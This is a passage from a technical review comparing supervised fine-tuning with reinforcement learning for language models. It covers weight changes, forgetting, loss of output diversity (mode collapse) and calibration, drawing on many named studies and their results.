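SFT also usually changes more of a model's weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published models with the ones they were trained from and measured the share of weights that had stayed the same. It was 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT and about 36% to 92% after RLVR. Of two models trained on mathematics from Qwen3-14B-Base, the SFT model kept 18.8% of its weights unchanged and the RL model kept 68.3%.

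Much of this contrast comes from rounding. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a very small update leaves the stored number unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the apparent sparsity of the weight changes disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their own training with a more precise format and found that RL then changed weights throughout the network, while performance stayed identical.

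Zhu and colleagues argue that where the weights change is more informative than how many change. A weight matrix has a few principal directions that account for most of its effect on the signals passing through it. SFT rotated these directions substantially, while RL left them mostly in place and made its changes along other directions. Five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same parts of each matrix.

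In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues trained the same model with SFT and with reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics problems and similar settings. SFT produced larger gains on mathematics and larger losses elsewhere. It also changed the weights more, particularly in the middle layers' feed-forward blocks, which some researchers associate with factual knowledge. They suspected that these changes had caused the losses on knowledge tests, so they froze parts of the model during SFT. The results were inconclusive, as one science benchmark improved and others got worse.

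*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation, rather than individual weights. It reports that RL preserved more of the starting circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct than SFT did, but learned the new science task more slowly. The RL run may therefore have changed the model less simply because it had made less progress when the researchers measured it. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changed the weights more than RL in every layer, but says the pattern of forgetting could reverse if RL made the larger updates.

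Weight changes are weak evidence about behaviour. In the toy task, they predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did, because some large changes caused no forgetting and some small ones caused a lot.

### Replies that defend supervised fine-tuning

The most serious challenge to the case against SFT concerns the learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a lower rate can greatly reduce the damage while giving comparable results on the new task. Joshi and colleagues later repeated the SFT runs from *Retaining by Doing* with the learning rate in the released training script, then tried lower rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update). The table shows the percentage-point change on the new task and, after the slash, the average change on the others.

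| Starting model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

When Joshi and colleagues searched for better SFT settings, most of the forgetting disappeared in all four cases. For the larger model on MMLU, where SFT had looked worst, they lowered the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-5}$ and the batch size from 128 to 16. SFT then matched RL on the new task and did not measurably harm performance on the others. The SFT examples came from another model, so off-policy data does not by itself cause severe forgetting. RL still forgot less in the smaller model. The comparison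 also favours SFT somewhat, because they ran RL only with settings meant to match the original.

The objection applies less directly to *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues had already tried learning rates down to $10^{-5}$ and batches of 16, and drew their curves through the best runs. Joshi and colleagues did show, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on a version of the same tool-use task, that two SFT runs with nearly equal accuracy can differ by nine points in how much they retain, but they did not repeat the RL side of that experiment.

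They instead compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method that learns from worked examples. The model writes its own answer, then learns from the probabilities given by a slowly updated copy of itself that has the worked example in its prompt. After tuning for both learning and retention, the two methods performed similarly on chemistry and tool use. On questions from the American bar examination, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before it forgot badly. On-policy data thus seems to provide a margin of safety against forgetting, though SFT can often do without it if developers choose the settings carefully.

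Preserving a model's abilities during SFT requires testing those abilities directly, because Joshi and colleagues found no warning of severe forgetting in the training loss or in the distance the weights had moved. Forgetting is still common under ordinary settings. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average across the models it tested. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that models with very long pretraining are more prone to lose old features when they learn new ones.

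A second group of replies concerns the data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that ordinary SFT can match RL on unfamiliar tasks when the examples are suitable. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that RL usually trains a model on far more text than SFT does. In its main experiment, on the base model Qwen2.5-7B, RL used eight answers per mathematics problem and SFT used one. RL raised the average score on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT did less well. With as many answers as RL, about 138,000 including wrong ones, SFT matched it on these tests. The best mixture, with 90% of the answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger one, did better.

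This is good evidence that SFT can generalise, but it doesn't show that SFT stays close to the base model. Hou and colleagues measured scores, not distance from the base model, and most of the text in their best mixture came from a model already trained with RL. If SFT copies that model well, the new model should end up near it, and so about as far from the base model as the RL-trained one.

### Instruction-tuned starting models and changed answers

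*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* started with instruction-tuned models, as did the replies by Joshi and colleagues. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that this is common in studies of retention and makes the effects of earlier alignment training hard to isolate. Some of the abilities that SFT damaged, such as following formatting instructions and refusing harmful requests, depend heavily on that earlier training. A model that loses them has moved away from its starting model but may be closer to the original base model in those respects.

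The starting model also affects how far RL has to go. An instruction-tuned model already answers most questions in a suitable form, so RL only has to make the correct answers more common. If a base model gives a proper answer to a bare question only once in a hundred attempts, any method that makes it answer every time must move it at least 4.6 nats on that prompt. RL's advantage could shrink in this case, because even the nearest solution is far from the base model. Experiments by Huan and colleagues suggest that some advantage remains, although they cover only one base model and one training subject.

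Even where RL doesn't reduce accuracy, it can change behaviour a great deal. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, RL on mathematics raised the base model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 9.2% to 45.7%. Mathematics problems cannot have taught it that much law, history or biology. It had probably learned to reason and to finish with an answer in the required form, so it no longer answered these questions as the base model did. A study that measures forgetting only as lost accuracy would miss this change.

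The rewards in these experiments came from automatic checks, and most of the training runs were short and narrow. None of the experiments compared SFT with RLHF. The results therefore best support the claim that SFT with typical settings moves a model further than RL when the model is learning a checkable skill. They give a reason to expect the same result when a base model is trained into a general assistant, but they don't test this directly.

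## Whether supervised fine-tuning narrows the range of answers

A model that used to give ten good answers to a question and now gives one has changed its behaviour, even if that answer is correct. When a model's output concentrates sharply on a few answers or patterns, researchers call it mode collapse. Several studies that measure a model after each stage of training find that SFT causes the largest single loss of variety, although many researchers first attributed mode collapse to RLHF.

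### A collapse first blamed on RLHF

The best-known early examples come from text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model. *Mysteries of mode collapse* compares it with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% under an even spread. People are also bad at choosing numbers at random, so a good imitation of a person might be biased too. *Mysteries of mode collapse* therefore also tests prompts in which the number comes from a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still gave one result, usually the highest, more probability than the others.

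When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer to the question, and it gave many of the tokens in that reply a probability above 99%. The author then edited the reply partway through and let the model continue. In one test, the edit claimed that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance. The model adapted to the edit for a while, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before, which said that the matter was up to the individual. The author found no such fixed endings in davinci.

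A third example was a story in the style of the forum 4chan, narrated by a lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had hired. Text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave soon after the story began. This was harder to explain than the stock reply about bugs, because OpenAI's fine-tuning data was unlikely to contain anything similar.

The post and its original title attributed all of this to RLHF. The author later added a correction, after several credible sources reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI then disclosed that it had used SFT, on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The standard example of what RLHF does to a model was therefore an example of SFT. RL may still have played a part, because the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, few if any of them base models. If RLHF had narrowed the range of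 answers from some of those models, SFT on their outputs could have reproduced that narrower range.

### The comparison with text-davinci-003

A later blog post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not share the preference for 97. Across four prompts that asked for a random number, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the two fine-tuned models. The post also reports that someone left in six of davinci's ten continuations of the lawyer story. Its author suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model's entropy near that of its starting model, while ordinary SFT has no such penalty.

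Readers raised two serious objections. One was that OpenAI had built both fine-tuned models from code-davinci-002, not from davinci. Some of the differences reported in the original post may therefore have been differences between the two base models. In the follow-up, adding code-davinci-002 to the random-number tests led to much the same conclusion, but the story test still used davinci.

The other objection was that the entropy of the next token doesn't always reveal when whole texts are alike. The OpenAI model that ended every story at a wedding party may have had ordinary entropy at each token, since a story can reach a wedding in many ways. The reader who raised this objection had written a lot of poetry with OpenAI's models, and found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive than text-davinci-002, which was more repetitive than davinci. The follow-up's author tried to compare whole texts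 by meaning, but gave up because the software judged similar texts to be far apart.

These posts show that severe mode collapse can follow SFT, but not whether it is worse after SFT or RLHF. Their evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and OpenAI had not published the training data of either model.

### Studies that measured each stage

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They measured differences in wording by counting distinct phrases, and differences in meaning with Sentence-BERT, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

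The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Choosing the best of 16 SFT summaries with the same reward model did not increase similarity across posts, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the increase. A stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and variety.

This is good evidence that RLHF narrows a model's range of answers further after SFT, at least for summaries. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in early tests on general instructions, but they suspect this was because their measures suit short texts. They did not measure the base model, so the experiment does not show how much variety SFT had removed.

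O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) examined each step in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measuring the diversity of a model's next-token predictions separately from that of its complete outputs. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Later researchers cite the study for tracing the loss of diversity on creative tasks to the reward step. This matters for the earlier dispute because researchers could blame different stages depending on whether they test next-token entropy or finished poems.

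*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that, on reasoning tasks, SFT raises accuracy on a single attempt but quickly lowers pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Subsequent RL does not restore pass@k. On two mathematics benchmarks, however, Wu and colleagues found that SFT raised pass@256 and RL lowered it. SFT evidently has no fixed effect on the range of problems a model can solve.

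*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) covers a longer training sequence. It measures diversity by how hard each further answer is for a language model to predict from the earlier ones. On two sets of prompts, diversity fell from the base model to SFT, again after DPO, and again after RLVR. The researchers had registered these comparisons in advance, and all of them were statistically significant.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as "Name a tree." For that prompt, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. Parikh then followed three openly published training sequences stage by stage and found that SFT moved answers the most towards those that most models give, while later stages changed little. Stock phrases and length cannot explain this result, because each answer was a single word.

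Parikh agrees with two other recent studies that SFT mostly strengthens preferences the base model already had. If so, the result fits the selection reading but contradicts the strict reading. The top answers are not simply the most common words. Choosing among the models' answers in proportion to word frequency would produce the top answer 12% of the time on average, but the models gave it 63% of the time.

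### Three ways of training Olmo 3

The most complete comparison so far is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). It covers 13 seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3: the base model and three lines of models descended from it. Olmo 3's developers published the training data and a copy of the model after each stage of training.

- The Think line learned to write out long reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data contained about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR followed.
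- The Instruct line answers directly. Its SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and DPO and RLVR again followed.
- The RL-Zero line consists of six models that the developers trained by RL directly from the base model, with no SFT or DPO. They rewarded different models for mathematics, programming, following instructions or a general mixture.

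Karouzos and colleagues gave these models 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, removed any written reasoning, and used Sentence-BERT to measure the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

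| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both lines that included SFT, the largest loss of diversity occurred at that stage. Another measure, an estimate of how many really different answers the 16 samples contain, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models.

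The Think line's short stories lost diversity in meaning, although their wording became more varied. The score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A GPT model used as a judge rated the final model's stories better than the base model's 97% of the time. Think lost even more diversity, 78%, on the questions about contested values, where a narrower range of answers could mean that some points of view disappear.

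### Lost mistakes and lost variety

Some loss of diversity is simply improvement. If a model used to give six different wrong answers to a sum and now always gives the right one, its answers are less varied and nobody would want the old variety back. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers:

1. They measured the average difference between all 16 answers to a prompt, which includes the variety among mistakes.
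2. They removed the wrong answers and measured the average difference between those that remained, provided there were at least two.
3. They compared both figures with the base model's. A fall in the second figure means that the correct answers themselves have become more alike.

On GSM8K, the base model's diversity score was 0.172 across all answers and 0.135 across correct ones. The final Think model's scores were 0.051 and 0.050. Training also narrowed the range of correct answers, since removing mistakes alone would have left their score near 0.135.

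Karouzos and colleagues estimated that real narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss of variety on instructions with checkable constraints, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another, HumanEval. These shares are approximate because the base model often gives two correct answers only on the easier problems, while the later models also do so on harder ones. The method can't be used for stories or questions of value, where a loss of variety matters most, because they have no correct answers.

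Narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and choosing the most common, even when the answers are right. The base model's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 24 percentage points when the researchers took the most common of its 16 answers. The Think model gained only 0.4 points, partly because it was already right 93% of the time and partly because its answers no longer varied much.

### Other explanations for the Olmo results

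The figures of 62% and 93% are weaker evidence than they seem that SFT narrows a model far more than RL does, because of several features of the comparison.

The Think line's SFT examples came from two models that had themselves been through RL. A model trained to copy a narrow teacher becomes narrow too, so the loss appears at the SFT stage even if RL caused it in the teacher. This may also apply to text-davinci-002. Two teachers also provide only two sources of style and opinion, however many examples they write. The 62% figure is therefore a result for SFT on these examples, and examples by many human writers might have produced a much smaller loss.

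The Instruct line's figure of 38% has a different problem, because its SFT stage began from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Diversity therefore rose during this stage, from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. This shows that SFT can widen a model's range of answers when the examples are broader than what the model currently produces, but not how the same examples would have affected the base model.

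Sampling settings could also exaggerate the differences. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely. Lowering the temperature affects an uneven distribution more than an even one. Suppose a base model gives ten answers with equal probability and a tuned model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the temperature of 0.6 applied to whole answers, two samples from the base model would still have a 90% chance of differing, while the tuned model's chance would fall from 32% to 16%. The researchers found that the base model's diversity was only 11% lower at 0.6 than at its recommended settings, but they did not run this check on the tuned models.

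Think models also write long reasoning before they answer, and this format might make their answers more alike. To test this, the researchers made the models skip the reasoning. They conclude that diversity did not recover on any task, which is true of most of their results but not of the summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on one set of news articles, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety probably came from bad summaries.

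The most important doubt concerns RL-Zero, because most of these models hardly improved, and a model that training has barely changed will keep most of its base model's diversity. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. In story writing, the judge preferred them to the base model about half the time.

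The cases where RL changed the model more are therefore more informative. On open-ended instructions, the judge preferred the answers of the RL-Zero model trained with the general reward to the base model's 77% of the time. Its diversity on that task fell from 0.319 to 0.155, between the two SFT models' scores of 0.141 and 0.170. Another RL-Zero model learned to solve about two thirds of the HumanEval problems. Its correct programs were about as similar to one another in meaning as the final Think model's, but remained more varied in structure. On these two tasks, RL's advantage over SFT largely disappeared.

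### What this means for the readings of the claim

The strict reading is clearly false, because the two SFT models kept on average 38% and 62% of the base model's diversity, so they cannot be giving each answer about as often as the base model does. The doubts about teachers and starting points affect only the explanation for this drop.

Whether SFT preserves the base model's range of answers better than RL depends on the kind of RL. The Olmo results suggest that SFT changes the range more than RL with automatic rewards does when that RL is run directly from the base model. The gap would probably be smaller if both methods had produced equally capable models. The evidence from Kirk and colleagues points the other way for RLHF, which removed a good deal of the variety that had survived SFT. But their RLHF run started from the SFT model, so its total distance from the base model includes both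 stages. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would start SFT and RLHF from the same base model, use examples that don't derive from RL, and stop when the two models were equally good.

### How the examples and the loss affect diversity

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow the range of answers because most datasets have only one answer to each prompt, and training tends to favour the most common patterns. In theory, it would reproduce the variety in its examples, so the answers would be narrow only if the data were.

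Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested models from several families, including three that had only been pretrained, and confirmed that answers became less varied after SFT. They attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining.

Their remedy changes the loss in two ways. The first gives more weight to examples to which the model assigns a low probability. With a typical setting, the update for a token that already has a probability of 0.9 shrinks to about 3% of its normal size, while the update for a token with a probability of 0.1 grows by about a fifth. The second calculates the loss from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. If the correct token has a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative has 0.1, the copy might give them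 0.96 and 0.04. Training therefore treats the model as more confident than it is, and stops raising the correct token's probability sooner. Models trained this way gave more varied answers of similar quality, which suggests that much of the narrowing comes from the usual loss rather than from imitation itself.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a self-supervised form of fine-tuning that makes a model's answers more varied than those of its base model. On a set of programming problems, the fine-tuned model's correct programs had a structural diversity of 0.264. The base model scored 0.175 at the temperature where it solved the most problems, and it did not match the fine-tuned model's diversity at any temperature.

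More varied SFT data does not always make the final model's answers more diverse. In the Olmo study, the Instruct line had more varied SFT data than the Think line but finished with slightly less diversity, because DPO removed most of the difference. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affected when the models lost diversity more than how much they lost overall.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) found a similar limit for a form of self-distillation, the on-policy method that Joshi and colleagues compared with SFT. The researchers gave the teaching copy of the model sets of worked examples that ranged from narrow to very diverse. With every set, the trained model did well on the task, but its answers all meant much the same thing. Self-distillation can therefore narrow a model's answers even though it helps the model keep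 its old abilities.

### Why a higher temperature does not restore the base model

If fine-tuning only made a model more confident in the answers it already preferred, users could undo the effect by sampling at a higher temperature. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula for the adjusted probability of a token:

$$q_T(w) = \frac{q(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_{v} q(v)^{1/T}}$$

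Here $q(w)$ is the model's probability for token $w$, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged. Higher values make them more even, and lower values make them less even.

Changing the temperature $T$ doesn't change which option is most likely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves this for whole answers, and also that temperature can't add an answer whose probability is zero. Adjusting the temperature can therefore restore the base model's diversity without restoring its distribution. In the earlier example, the base model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose that after fine-tuning these become 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02. At a temperature of about 4.3, the tuned model gives A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.29, 0.50 and 0.21. The chance that two answers differ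 is again 62%, as in the base model, but the probabilities of A and B are roughly swapped.

A further problem is that real models apply temperature to each token, so raising it can add more nonsense than sensible variety. Suppose a tuned model gives the top token a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives 0.99% between them, and 50,000 tokens that make no sense in context the remaining 0.01%. At a temperature of 1.4, the top token has 91%, the sensible alternatives 7% and the nonsense 3%. At 1.9, the top token has 39%, the alternatives 10% and the nonsense 51%. The nonsensical tokens gain more than the sensible ones at 1.9 because there are so many of them.

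*Mysteries of mode collapse* reports this pattern in text-davinci-002. The model's answers about bugs hardly changed at a temperature of 1.4. At 1.9, they followed the stock reply at first but soon turned into a jumble of words. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports a related result for an OLMo model, in which higher temperatures raised entropy but did not make the output match the distribution of the training text.

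*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested two models that researchers had fine-tuned on answers to a survey of people's values. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed some individual answers, 7.1% of them in one model, but hardly increased the overall spread. Sampling at a temperature of 1 uses the model's unmodified distribution, so this test rules out low-temperature sampling as the cause of the narrow spread. It does not show how higher temperatures would affect the spread.

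The base model's variety may nevertheless survive inside the tuned model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored the original pretrained weights in some of a fine-tuned model's layers. The model's correct answers became more varied, with only minor changes in quality, and the gain persisted at higher temperatures. Text-davinci-002 likewise gave a fairly even spread of random numbers when the prompt imitated a Python programming session. In that model at least, an unusual prompt could avoid the collapse.

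## Whether the model's confidence stays accurate

When a model's answers to a question become less varied, the model in effect becomes more confident in the answers that remain. This is a problem only if the model is more confident in those answers than their accuracy justifies. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are well calibrated on many kinds of question. They also give a theoretical reason to expect SFT, but not RL or DPO, to preserve this calibration. The evidence only partly supports this prediction, since several other studies found that SFT itself makes a model overconfident.

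### Confidence in a meaning

On a multiple-choice question, a single token can carry the whole answer, so its probability can serve as the model's confidence. Open questions are harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with separate probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure confidence in an answer's meaning:

1. The model answers the same question 50 times at a temperature of 1.
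2. A program groups the answers that mean the same. In mathematics it compares final results. For other questions, a second language model reduces each answer to its core and judges which ones agree.
3. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence. The model counts as right if that group's answer is correct.
4. The researchers repeat this for many questions and compare the confidence with the proportion the model gets right.

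If a model is asked for Australia's capital 50 times, and 35 of its answers mean Canberra, 12 Sydney and 3 Melbourne, its confidence in Canberra is 70%. Canberra is correct, but we can't tell from one question whether 70% was the right level of confidence. If the model has 70% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets only 60 right, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. If it has 90% confidence on each of another 100 questions and gets 88 right, it is overconfident by 2 points. The average gap is 6 points, so its calibration error is 0.06.

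### The argument from the loss

The theory starts from the fact that an overconfident model could lower its loss with a simple correction. In the example, the model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the largest group by 6/7, and of every other answer by 4/3, brings its confidence down to 60%. The average cross-entropy loss on those questions then changes by

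$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx -0.023$$

Suppose a correction raises or lowers the largest group's probability by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction can lower its loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that training with cross-entropy loss makes any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Whether a correction is easy depends on whether the model can predict its own answers. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Canberra" less likely it may have to adjust its first word, before it names any city. It can do this without the correct answer if it already has an estimate of how often it will end up saying "Canberra". They have proved only weaker versions of these two steps, and they call the full mechanism a conjecture.

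SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the argument can apply to it too. But the argument requires that the test questions resemble the training data and that training stop before the loss on unseen text starts to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues think the second condition explains why base language models are better calibrated than many image classifiers, whose developers often train past that point. SFT can break both conditions. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, kept training long after the loss on held-out examples had begun to rise. A low loss on replies to users' requests is also little guarantee of good calibration on trivia questions, which the training examples may barely cover.

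### What a reward does to confidence

Suppose a model cannot tell certain questions apart, and the correct answer is X for 60% of them and Y for the rest. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model answers X 60% of the time. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, answering in those proportions earns an average of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, whereas always answering X earns 0.60. The policy with the highest reward therefore gives X with 100% confidence, although X is correct for only 60% of the questions.

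A KL penalty reduces this effect but does not remove it. If the reference model gives X 60% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy gives X about 92% of the time.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) similarly argue that repeated updates in common RL algorithms concentrate probability on answers with even a slight advantage. They extend the argument to DPO, whose loss does not account for how often each answer should appear. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also attributes overconfidence to the structure of RLVR, because the reward depends only on whether the whole answer is correct.

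These arguments are about which way the objective pushes a model, and a short training run may not move it far. Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory gives no reason to expect good calibration after RL, but they do not say that it rules good calibration out.

### Tests on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, written reasoning before the answer.

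Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many of the instruction-tuned models were not, and most of these were overconfident. Calibration also depended heavily on the style of answer. For the tuned Qwen3-32B on OpenMathInstruct-2, calibration error ranged from 0.08 to 0.92 across the three styles.

Written reasoning also worsened the base models' calibration in mathematics, but it made them underconfident. On GSM8K, a base model's most common answer was almost always right, although many of its 50 attempts reached some other answer. This fits the theory, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation in advance. The researchers tested this explanation by training small sets of extra weights on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's own distribution of final answers directly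 from the question. Models that learned this more easily were better calibrated. Models trained with RLVR usually write out their reasoning, so some of their poor calibration may come from the reasoning rather than the reward.

The experiment closest to the claim compares the base Mistral-7B model with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and then DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated, while the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. This matches the theory's prediction, but the experiment covers only one base model. Because DPO is not RL, the result also cannot show what RLHF or RLVR would have done to the same SFT model.

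The other tuned models do not fill this gap, because most had been through several kinds of training before the researchers tested them. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed "RL instruction-tuning" for breaking calibration. In the ICLR 2026 version, they changed this to "instruction-tuning procedures", which fits their evidence better.

### Studies that found harm from supervised fine-tuning

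The idea that post-training harms calibration goes back at least to 2022, and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made it widely known. The report found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was less so. Researchers still cite this finding, for example in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment* (2026). But the report compared the model only before and after all of its post-training, so it cannot show which stage reduced its calibration.

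In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the stages separately and got a result that doesn't fit the theory well. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on either Alpaca, a set of examples written by a GPT model, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. They then tested the models' confidence in the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

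SFT generally made calibration worse, and more so with Alpaca than with the more varied OpenAssistant data. Calibration also worsened with more passes over the data. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than LLaMA after one pass, but its calibration then deteriorated quickly. Training only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, prevented most of the harm. RLHF on top of the Alpaca model caused no significant further harm to calibration.

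The effect of repeated passes suggests that overfitting could reconcile this with the theory. Pretraining on huge and varied text improved calibration, while several passes over a small dataset probably overfitted the model to it. The cross-entropy loss then no longer protects calibration on other text. The RLHF result is weaker evidence that RL is harmless, because Zhu, Xu and colleagues used LoRA for that stage, and LoRA had also limited the damage from SFT. The starting model was also already miscalibrated, which may have left less calibration for RLHF to damage.

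More recent work also found harm from SFT. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT on examples in widely used languages can greatly increase a model's confidence in less common languages, with little or no gain in accuracy. Label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than fully certain of each token in the examples, reduced the problem.

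*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that instruction tuning harms calibration and that the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turns from the model's, harms it further. Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied the identical answer. This difference does not arise when a base model is tested on plain text. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that rewording a question can also change a model's distribution of answers a great deal. Comparisons that use different prompts for base and tuned models therefore measure the effects of the prompts as well as the training.

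The effect of SFT can also depend on how confidence is measured. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined how well several confidence scores separate better answers from worse ones, with higher figures meaning better separation. On a reading-comprehension test, SFT raised the figure from 0.064 to 0.345 for average token probability, but lowered it from 0.094 to −0.238 for a score that adds up the probabilities of several candidate answers. These figures don't measure calibration, since a model can rank its answers correctly and still be too confident in all of them.

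### Supervised fine-tuning and RL from the same starting model

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared supervised fine-tuning with RL on three Qwen3 models. They trained on 500 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and, separately, on 500 examples from an OpenAI dataset for detecting unsafe prompts. They also tested each trained model on a second dataset of the same kind. For RL they used GRPO without a KL penalty. The table shows accuracy and, after the slash, calibration error, both as percentages, for the largest model, which has eight billion parameters.

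| Test | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (training task) | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6 / 7.2 | 91.8 / 4.3 | 94.4 / 4.9 |
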